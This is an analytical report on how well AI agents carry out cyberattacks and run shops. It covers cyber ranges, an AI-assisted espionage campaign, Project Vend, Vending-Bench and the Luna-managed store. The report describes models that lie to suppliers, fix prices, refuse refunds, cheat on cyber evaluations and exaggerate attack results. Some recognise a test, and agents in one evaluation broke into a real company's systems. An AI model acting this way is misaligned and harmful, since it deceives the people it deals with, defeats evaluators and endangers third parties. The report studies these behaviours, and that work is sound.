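Evidence of novelty is stronger in the search for software flaws. In its May report, Google described the first zero-day exploit it had found in attackers' hands that it believed they had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit is a program that takes advantage of a flaw the software's maker has not yet had a chance to fix. The criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but Google found it first and may have prevented this.

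The exploit worked only for someone who already had a valid password. Google had high confidence that a model helped find and exploit the flaw, partly because the script was written like a textbook and included an invented severity score. Those features are good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model for the code. Google also argued that the flaw, a contradiction in the program's logic, was of a kind that leading models are good at spotting.

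Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* reported that by November 2026 Google had found a system called exploit_agent that analysed software flaws and attacked them without human involvement. Two months earlier, Google had said that it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets. However, exploit_agent attacked flaws that software makers had just announced and fixed, so it relied on some users not having installed the fix. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said that most attackers were still going after known problems, only faster and on a larger scale.

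Zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, with a jump to 22 in August, according to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*. The total number of disclosed flaws and exploits nearly doubled over the first eight months of 2026. These counts include flaws that people found without AI, so they don't measure how much of the rise is due to models. At least until August, they fit Hultquist's description better than they fit a flood of new discoveries.

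There is less evidence that models can make malware spread and survive. The NYU prototype stayed on one machine. JADEPUFFER reached its second server because an agent broke into it, which is more like an attack on a company network than the spread of a worm. According to NTN24, the attack tools that Google examined were designed more for speed than stealth and left recognisable traces. Google expects such tools to become stealthier as models improve.

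### Whether code was ever the bottleneck

A model that writes code should make little difference to attackers if they never lacked it. Criminals could already rent finished ransomware from groups such as LockBit for a subscription or a share of the profits. Many don't need malware at all. In 82% of the attacks that the security company CrowdStrike recorded in 2025, the attackers used stolen passwords and legitimate software instead (The Hacker News, *ThreatsDay Bulletin*, 2026).

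The best reply is to accept all this but argue that the scarce resource was skilled labour. In an attack without malware, a person types commands, reads the results and decides what to do next. An agent does the same kind of work when it orders paper cups. CrowdStrike's 82% therefore measures how much work an agent might take over, and JADEPUFFER suggests that an operator with little skill can already hand over much of it.

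Raz and colleagues argue that cheaper attacks would make small businesses worth targeting. Average ransom payments had passed $2 million by 2025, and gangs concentrated on large victims because each attack took skilled people. One run of the NYU prototype would cost about $0.70 with a commercial model, or almost nothing with a downloaded one. But that covers only the stages that the prototype carried out. Breaking in, negotiating and collecting the ransom would cost extra, and those may be the expensive parts.

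Other figures support the reply less than they seem to. CrowdStrike counted 89% more attacks by adversaries who use AI than in 2024, but some of the increase may come from existing attackers who have started using AI. It also found that criminals took an average of 29 minutes to get from the first machine to a second, much less than the year before, but it attributed this mainly to stolen passwords.

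The reply seems right that models relieve a shortage of labour, but attackers then face other constraints. In its September report, Google called the cost of good models and computing power one of the main barriers for attackers who want to use AI. Somebody also has to check whether the code works. After developers fixed two flaws in the programming language PHP in October 2026, hundreds of supposed demonstrations of how to exploit them, probably written by models, appeared online. According to NTN24, defenders had to check or dismiss them while looking for signs of real attacks.

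## A simulated attack on a company network

The ransomware prototype from New York University stayed on a single machine, but an attacker who wants to take over a company has to work through its whole network. Much of the public evidence on whether a language model can do this alone comes from a cyber range (a closed, simulated network for testing attacks) called The Last Ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built it.

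### The range and the scoring

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers in four separate sections. Experts built in weaknesses that form a chain of 32 steps, from a first look around the network to complete control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the chain.

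The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in from outside. It runs as an agent with a simple scaffold. Software checks which of the 32 steps the model has completed, so nobody has to judge the attack.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated attack in which the model gets feedback only on whether it has finished the whole task. Whether it is halfway there or on the wrong track has to be inferred from what the computers on the network send back.

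Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, counting both what the model reads and what it writes. An agent rereads its record of the attack before each command, so if the record is 100,000 tokens long, the limit allows about 1,000 commands. A full run with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85, surely less than an expert would charge for 20 hours of work.

### Results

| Model | Results published | Average steps (of 32) | Attempts that finished |
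|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | – | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | – | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Strongest US models | July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, also from Anthropic, was the first model to finish the range. It completed roughly 220 steps across ten attempts. Three complete runs account for 96 of those steps, so the seven unfinished runs averaged about 18, slightly more than Opus 4.6's average across all its attempts.

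Ten attempts are too few to compare models precisely. The 95% confidence interval for a model's true success rate is about 7% to 65% if it finishes 3 of 10 attempts, and about 26% to 88% if it finishes 6. The scores for the two versions of Mythos Preview could therefore differ by luck alone. But the newer version also finished 3 of 10 attempts at a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before. Cooling Tower focuses on the computers that control industrial equipment, and the earlier version had got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems.

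The most recent results come from July 2026, when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports its score alongside those of the strongest American models, which it doesn't name. Kimi K3 finished the range in one of ten attempts. Four models that their developers keep on their own servers had already finished it. Kimi K3's result is more important than it looks because Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model. Once people have their own copy, the developer can no longer monitor how they use it or withdraw it.

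It's harder to say why the weaker models stop where they do. GLM-5.2, another downloadable model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI points out that such a model may lack the skill for one particular step or may be unable to follow a long plan, and that the step count doesn't show which. A model that lacks one skill might finish the range after a little extra training or a hint from a person, but one that can't follow a long plan would probably still fail at another step.

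Some models may also have needed a larger token budget. McFadyen and colleagues compared five models on the range and found that three were still completing more steps as they approached 100 million tokens. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had stopped improving well short of the end, and the newer version of Mythos Preview had levelled off near the top.

High scores need checking too. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that completes a test through a shortcut the test's designers overlooked may show real hacking skill, but not necessarily the skill the test was meant to measure.

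### The trend in task length

AISI uses a different test to estimate how fast models are improving. It is a set of shorter tasks that each require a narrow skill, such as attacking a website or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that human experts were timed completing over a third of the tasks, and experts estimated how long the others would take. AISI then calculates how long a task can take an expert before a model's success rate falls below 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

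In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, which raised its estimate of annual growth from about 2.8-fold to about 5.9-fold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

AISI's tasks had become too easy to show how long a task must be before these models start to fail. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to compare new models with old ones.

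The general direction is more certain than any exact figure. The 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus tested ten security professionals for comparison and used a 50% success rate, at which the best models could handle tasks of about three hours.

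Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. AISI's own tests are among the fifteen, so this is only partly independent confirmation. According to Epoch AI, some people saw no difference between the two models because they were looking at scores for an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about level with GPT-5.5.

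### A network without defenders

The Last Ones has no staff watching for intruders and no software that blocks suspicious activity, and a model isn't penalized for doing things that would set off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI add that the range was deliberately built with an attack path, so a model that keeps looking will eventually find a way through. A real network may not have such a path. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks it already has access to, and says it can't be sure about well-defended ones.

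Defenders would also make repeated attempts less valuable, because the first failure may alert the security team, who can then lock the attacker out.

Current models seem likely to attract defenders' attention. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in March 2026 that the models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested models on a separate set of simulated networks and found that they could alter their attack code to get past some defences on individual machines. But they still left warning signs and often broke down in long chains of steps, and their performance varied a lot from one run to the next.

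Newer models still face this difficulty. OpenAI (2026) classes GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, meaning that it can find previously unknown flaws if it has the right tools and access. Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models, agrees in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. But Astra did not succeed against thoroughly secured systems. It scored 52% for evasion, compared with 51% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

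This is little comfort to a small business that installs updates late and has no security staff, because its network may be more like the range than like a hardened target, and attackers can choose whom to attack. The lack of defenders therefore makes the range a worse guide to attacks on banks and governments than to attacks on small firms.

### Why hacking suits language models

Hacking gives feedback about as quickly as coding does. A tester can also restore a simulated network to its starting state and repeat the attack with the same model or another one.

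The software that scores a test can also provide the score for reinforcement learning, so a model can practise on a simulated network thousands of times without an expert reading its attempts. This gives the model far more practice than a human hacker could get, though the skill may not carry over to unfamiliar networks.

Checkable results help a model during an attack as well as in training. A model may claim to have found a flaw in a program when there is none, but a working exploit shows that the flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos Preview raises relatively few false alarms. The check doesn't prevent every false alarm, however. When the model examined curl, a widely used and heavily inspected program, it reported one real flaw of low severity and four that were false.

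McFadyen and colleagues measured how much such feedback helps on other kinds of task. They let models submit answers repeatedly, and in some runs told them whether each answer was right. On a set of software engineering problems, repeated attempts raised the success rate by 16.0 percentage points with feedback and 12.7 without it. On difficult questions from many academic fields, the gains were 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. Feedback made no clear difference to the success rate in advanced mathematics or in a test of command-line work, so its value depends on whether a model can use the knowledge that its answer was wrong.

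Stealth fits this pattern less well than any other part of hacking. An intruder who sets off a silent alarm sees no change on the screen and may find out only when the defenders act. The Last Ones doesn't score stealth, so training on similar ranges wouldn't reward a model for it. This may be why Astra's evasion score barely moved while its other cyber skills improved sharply, although comparing two models can't establish the cause.

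### A real espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its Claude models to break into organisations and steal information. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

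Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work, from surveying the targets' systems to sorting the stolen data by its value to intelligence officers. People chose the targets and decided when to move from surveying to attacking, whether to use stolen passwords and which data to take. In its shorter announcement, Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per target. During one phase, the model worked for one to four hours, and the person in charge took two to ten minutes to review its findings and approve the next move.

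The model often exaggerated what it had achieved and sometimes made things up. Some passwords it claimed to have obtained didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. An invented secret in an intelligence report is more troublesome than an invented password on The Last Ones, which would fail and earn no credit, because no computer will reject the secret and somebody may believe it.

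Outside security researchers questioned how autonomous the operation was, and Anthropic's account gives them little to check because it doesn't name the victims or include the technical traces that other investigators could use to recognise the attack. Anthropic could see what the group asked of Claude, but not everything the group did elsewhere. It inferred the 80–90% figure from the speed, number and pattern of requests. Anthropic also corrected its announcement, which had first said that the model made thousands of requests per second. The corrected version says that the model made thousands of requests at the peak of the attack, often several per second.

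Even if the figure is accurate, it may make the model's contribution sound larger than it was. Ordinary hacking tools already automate many routine operations, and the group relied overwhelmingly on existing tools like these. The people's 10–20% included choosing where to attack and designing the system that divided the work into tasks. Anthropic's full report applies the model's share to tactical work, while its announcement makes the stronger claim that the share applies to the whole campaign.

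GTG-1002 nevertheless got into real organisations about seven months before any model had finished The Last Ones. A model can evidently be useful in a serious attack before it can complete one alone, as long as people choose the targets, check its claims and take over the decisions it handles badly. A model gets no such help on the range, so the results probably understate what a skilled group could do with the same model against a weak target. The range also has no defenders, so the results overstate what the model could do alone against a strong one.

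In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

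## The shop in Anthropic's office and the vending-machine simulation

A model running a shop gets slower feedback than one attacking a network, and it also has to deal with customers who may dispute its prices. In 2025 Anthropic let a language model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety and had already built a simulated vending-machine business for models to manage.

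### The first month

The shop in Anthropic's *Project Vend* consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. An agent called Claudius, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran it. Its instructions were to make a profit by stocking popular products and to keep its balance above zero. It could search the web, send emails, change prices at the checkout, and message its customers, who were Anthropic employees, on Slack. It could also keep notes, which it needed because the shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once.

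Staff from Andon Labs restocked the shelves for an hourly fee. They also played the part of the wholesaler, although the agent didn't know this.

Claudius was good at finding products. When employees asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch goods. It started accepting pre-orders after an employee suggested it, and it refused requests for harmful substances.

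Claudius was much worse at making money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge that had the same drink for free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

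Claudius's steepest loss came from selling metal cubes. An employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very heavy metal, and other employees then wanted metal cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, bought a lot of them and offered them for less than it had paid.

Employees also talked Claudius into handing out discount codes and giving some items away, including a tungsten cube. One employee questioned the 25% discount for Anthropic employees, since they made up 99% of the customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced it would end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The shop lost money over the month.

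Claudius evidently knew enough about business to see what was wrong with the discount, but it couldn't stick to a decision when the next customer asked for a favour. Anthropic suspects this is because training models to be helpful makes them too ready to grant requests. That is plausible, but Anthropic didn't test it by running the shop with a differently trained model.

The strangest failure began on 31 March 2025, when Claudius described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee named Sarah, who didn't exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the cartoon family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a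 language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff.

Claudius then noticed that it was April Fool's Day. It invented a meeting at which security staff told it that somebody had modified it as a joke to believe it was human, and it went back to work. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode, though it had told the agent some false things about its situation, such as that it was using email when its messages went through Slack.

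### Better tools, procedures and extra agents

Anthropic thought that better tools and models could fix many of these failures, and it kept the shop open. Its second report, *Project Vend* (2025), appeared in December, after the agent had moved to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5. By then the business had machines in New York and London as well as San Francisco, and few weeks still ended in a loss. Anthropic acknowledged that the business still couldn't reliably make a profit on even its most popular items.

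It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the newer models, because Anthropic changed many other things over the same months. The agent could now always see what it had paid for each item, which addressed the problem of selling below cost. It also got a database of customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and a way to collect payment before placing an order. A person still had to approve its purchases.

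According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was instructing Claudius to look up prices and delivery times before replying to requests for new products. In the first month, it had answered these requests with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. After the change, prices rose and waits got longer, but Claudius could meet the prices and dates it quoted.

The later agent also faced an easier test because employees had grown tired of pressing for discounts. Andon Labs bought a laser engraver, which made it much easier to earn a profit on tungsten cubes with logos. The shop's better financial results were therefore partly due to decisions that people made.

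Anthropic also added two agents. One, Clothius, designed and ordered custom clothing and other branded goods, many of which made a decent profit. Anthropic thinks Clothius helped because it had a separate job, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

The other agent, Seymour Cash, was meant to be a strict chief executive. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But much of the generosity just took another form, as refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash turned down more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. In one message, it reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and miscalculated the shortfall as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80. Some nights the two agents chatted for hours about "eternal transcendence".

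Anthropic suspects the business started to make money despite its chief executive, Cash. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots, so it was a poor check on mistakes that both tended to make.

Some of the remaining mistakes could have had legal consequences. Both agents were ready to sign a contract that fixed the January price of onions in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It also let a man named Mihir become chief executive because a colleague claimed, without evidence, to have the votes of a whole department. The experimenters had to put Cash back in charge.

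The agent had become better at trading with people who dealt with it in good faith. It remained easy to exploit, even though it ran on newer models.

### The Wall Street Journal's newsroom

As its own employees lost interest in tricking the agent, Anthropic handed control of a machine to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who tried the set-ups from both phases and found creative ways to get things for free. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, one agent ran the kiosk and another acted as its chief executive, with a starting balance of $1,000. The business ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and these orders ruined it.

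The reporters were trying to break the system, so their trial doesn't show what would happen with ordinary customers. But any shop open to the public will meet some people who want to cheat it, and the newsroom trial suggests that adding an AI chief executive was not enough to protect the stock. The chat channel that let Claudius take unusual orders also let customers try to manipulate it, which they can't do with an ordinary vending machine because they can't talk to it.

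### The original simulation

The simulated business came before the office shop. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether models could stay consistent over a long series of easy tasks. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to keep a vending machine at its location. It searches for suppliers and emails them, and another language model writes their replies using real information about the companies. The goods arrive a few days later, and the agent tells a second agent, which stands in for a human worker, to stock the machine.

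The simulation uses a formula in place of customers. Each product has a reference price, a normal number of daily sales and a price elasticity, which measures how much sales change when the price changes. If a drink normally sells 10 cans a day at $2 and has an elasticity of −1.5, raising the price by 10%, to $2.20, cuts sales by about 15%, to 8.5 cans. The program then adjusts this number for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety of products in the machine, and adds some random variation.

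The score was the agent's cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs. One person with the same tools and no prior knowledge of the task scored $844.

This comparison makes the model look better than it was. The person played for five hours, which covered 67 simulated days, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept making sales for 102 days on average. Much of the model's wealth was also unsold stock. Of ten runs by the two best models, only one ended with more cash than the original $500. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results also varied widely, and in its worst run it sold nothing. A single human attempt can't show how much people's results vary, but the participant thought bankruptcy very unlikely however often they played.

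Most failures started when the agent tried to stock the machine on the morning a delivery was due, before the goods had arrived. It got an error and treated this as a serious problem, when it only needed to wait. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and, when the $2 fee kept leaving its account, reported the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, accused a supplier of cheating it and gave him one second to pay compensation.

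Such failures arose mainly because an agent misread its situation once and then based further decisions on the mistake instead of recovering. A full memory seems a less likely cause, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet's memory filled up after 51 days on average, about half the time it took for sales to stop. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents with more memory did worse.

### A full year with dishonest suppliers

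Andon Labs used what it had learned from its real machines to design a harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which suppliers may overcharge, deliver something other than what they promised or go out of business. Deliveries can be late, and unhappy customers can demand refunds. The agent again starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee, but it now has to run the business for a simulated year. Its score is its bank balance at the end, so unsold stock doesn't count. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row.

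Scores have risen quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 led in early 2026 with an average of about $8,000, and by September GPT-6 Astra had reached $15,515. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report, Gemini 4 Carbon was leading in mid-November with $16,484. Its lead over Astra is smaller than the $1,074 margin Andon Labs gives for Astra's score, so the order of the top two could be due to chance.

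Andon Labs found that the best models kept using their tools at a steady rate all year and were good at getting low prices from suppliers. These models largely overcame the breakdowns of the original test, in which every model's sales eventually stopped.

The leading models could still earn much more. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000 in the year, and Gemini 4 Carbon earned about 26% of that. An actual person playing the simulation might earn far less than the estimate.

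### Lies and price-fixing

The instructions tell the agent that only its bank balance at the end of the year will count, and several models have tried to raise it dishonestly. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 avoided paying refunds. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes models lying to suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told a rival supplier that it paid $1.00, and the rival matched the false price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made up the number on purpose.

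Agents have fixed prices in Vending-Bench Arena, a version of the simulation in which several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another. Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its competitors to coordinate prices, and bottled water rose to $3. Such agreements don't always last. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

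Models can also call price-fixing wrong and still do it. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered presenting a price agreement as "market stabilization". It was the only model to start price-fixing in five games against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, yet it finished behind both.

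| Model | Average balance after a year, one machine | Conduct that Andon Labs described |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price-fixing in all six of its Arena games |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Deceived others and sought power over them |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; refused most refunds |
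| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds; rejected price-fixing about 30 times |

Dishonesty wasn't necessary for a high score, since Astra earned more than any of the models that lied. Price-fixing can't have raised the balances in the table, because those runs had no competitors. Lies to suppliers and refused refunds could have raised them, and the false soda price did save money. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models and scored lower, which fits the idea that misconduct raises scores. But models differ in many ways besides honesty, so comparing two of them can't show how honesty affected the score.

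A low score may therefore reflect what a model is willing to do as well as what it can do. To separate the two, testers could run the same model with and without an instruction to deal honestly, and see how much lower its balance was with the instruction.

### How well the simulated profits match real ones

The best check on the simulation would be to have the same model, with the same scaffold, run a simulated shop and a real one, then compare the accounts. Project Vend only roughly approximates this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had beaten the human player in the simulation by February 2025, and within a few months the newer Claude Sonnet 3.7 had lost money running the office shop.

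The two settings also exposed different weaknesses. Simulated customers respond to the price, the weather and the calendar, so they couldn't talk the agent into a discount or ask it for a tungsten cube. The agent's problems in the simulation came from misunderstanding deliveries, while the most expensive problems in the office came from customers. Vending-Bench 2 adds more conflict, but mainly with suppliers, and customers still buy according to a formula. An agent that refuses a refund in the simulation saves the money, whereas a real customer might stop coming and tell colleagues to do the same. Real competitors who fix prices also risk prosecution.

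Vending-Bench 2 also leaves out some costs. It gives the agent tools to move stock into the machine, but Andon Labs charged Claudius by the hour for this work. If a restocking visit cost $25 and the machine needed three a week, the bill would be $3,900 a year, about a quarter of Astra's final balance. Running the model for a simulated year costs about $810 with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, which would not wipe out either model's profit.

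Accounts from real machines are just as hard to compare, partly because people keep rescuing the agents. The simulated agent has no person to turn to, so its task is harder in that respect than Claudius's. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) records seven machines in company offices and more than $14,000 in sales, or about $2,000 a machine before subtracting the cost of the goods.

A good score on Vending-Bench 2 is fair evidence that a model can keep buying, pricing and restocking for a long time without losing track. It is much weaker evidence that the model can deal with a persuasive customer, or with employees, whom an agent had to manage in a later street shop. Readers also can't tell from the final balance which skill produced it, so *AutoVend* (2026), a newer simulation with machines at several sites, scores separate parts of the work as well.

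Models may also recognise the simulation. According to 新智元, Claude Fable 5.2 recalled from the original paper that each product had an elasticity, a reference price and base sales. When a supplier went bankrupt or a customer complained, it suspected a trick by the testers. It placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts, and it haggled weakly. It came twelfth with $9,628. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to its caution.

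## A San Francisco shop with an AI manager and human staff

In April 2026 Andon Labs put an agent called Luna in charge of Andon Market, a shop in Cow Hollow, an expensive district of San Francisco. Luna had to find employees, schedule them and eventually consider dismissing them. The agent in Anthropic's office had no staff to manage, because Andon Labs sent its own people to fill the shelves.

The company's founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. They put $100,000 in a bank account, gave Luna a debit card and told it to make a profit. Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the shop opened, according to *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. By July it was running on Claude Fable 5, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run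 Stores* (2026). However, *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026) still named Sonnet 4.6 in mid-August. The founders intend to keep trying new models, so the shop's accounts don't measure any single model.

### Luna's work and the work left to people

Luna designed the brand, picked the stock and set the prices and opening hours. It monitors the shop through security cameras and communicates with people by email, phone and Slack. It found painters for the walls on Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report.

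People handled the tasks that required legal personhood or a physical body. Andon Labs signed the lease and obtained the permits. It is also the workers' formal employer and sorts out their pay if Luna cancels a shift. The workers open the door, stock the shelves and watch for shoplifters. These are mostly limits on Luna's access and are little evidence of its competence as a manager.

Luna advertised for staff and held about 20 interviews of 5 to 15 minutes each, with its camera off. It turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience. RetailWire reports that Luna did most of the talking and offered jobs to about half of the applicants. Luna chose not to mention in its job advertisements that an AI ran the shop, reasoning that disclosing this would deter good candidates. When one applicant pointed out that she couldn't see its face, Luna replied that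 it was an AI and had no face.

By late April three people worked there. Luna paid Felix Johnson $24 an hour and the other two $22, and explained that Johnson had more experience.

### Schedules, orders and false answers

Luna forgot to schedule anyone for opening day. Later that month it got the schedule so wrong that the shop closed for three days. It also approved every request for time off, including last-minute ones that left nobody to open the shop, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which summarises a later New York Times report. Employees arrived late 27 times, and Luna answered with some version of "no worries". One employee, Kaia Rivera, said it was probably the most lenient boss she had ever had, but that she had to "boss the boss" because it forgot things.

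Luna's buying was erratic too. It kept ordering candles until the shop had them in many different shapes, sizes and scents. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise.

Luna also told people things that weren't true. RetailWire, citing NBC News, reports that Luna claimed to sell tea when the shop had none. When a worker who had forgotten her credit card asked for a small advance on her pay, Luna offered to send the money through Venmo, a payment app on which it had no account. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of harm from AI, classes the case as an incident because of Luna's false statements and surveillance of workers. The entry draws on the same news coverage, so it doesn't independently confirm what happened.

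### The dismissal

In July, Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It did so after an Andon Labs employee asked it to search its memory for its policies and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but had stopped applying it after the staff handbook dropped out of its working memory.

Luna first recommended a formal warning. It changed its recommendation only after the Andon Labs employee told it to "think about if this is really the right fit", which Petersson admitted was a leading question, according to Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store*. People at Andon Labs then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

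Stan reports that Luna had already issued warnings and arranged extra training over several months, but Entrepreneur says its only response to lateness was reassurance. Either way, a person noticed that the problem needed a decision and steered Luna towards one. Petersson thought a human manager would have fired the worker much sooner.

Fable 5 doesn't seem to have made Luna any stricter. In another incident in July, an employee warned that they would be half an hour late, then stopped replying and opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna, running on Fable 5, recorded this as "no issue".

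### The losses

Entrepreneur reports that the shop was down $62,000 after about four months. Mint, citing TIME, reports that the shop's bank balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, a loss of $38,814. Both reports describe the shop's finances in about August, so they can't both be right unless they count different things. The $62,000 figure is close to the remaining balance, so someone may have mistaken the money left for the money lost.

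Luna's estimates fit the smaller loss. Observer reports that in the spring Luna estimated monthly operating costs at about $14,300 and revenue at $6,000 to $8,000, a shortfall of $6,300 to $8,300 a month. The shop had already lost $13,000 by late April. Four more months at that rate would bring the total loss to between $38,200 and $46,200.

Four months' rent is $30,000, which would account for 48% of a $62,000 loss or 77% of a $38,814 loss. The rent was roughly equal to the shop's revenue, so the shop would barely have broken even with free stock and unpaid staff. Over the full three years the rent comes to $270,000, far more than the money Luna started with.

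Luna calculated that the shop would break even on sales of about $500 a day, or $15,000 a month, roughly twice what it was selling. This estimate looks too low. One attendant working eight hours a day at $22 an hour costs about $5,300 a month, and rent brings the total to $12,800. An operating budget of $14,300 leaves only $1,500 for everything else, and stock alone would probably cost several times that for a shop selling $15,000 of goods a month.

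Luna had also forecast a profit within three months. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the founders thought this unlikely. The shop did not make a profit in that time.

### The café in Stockholm

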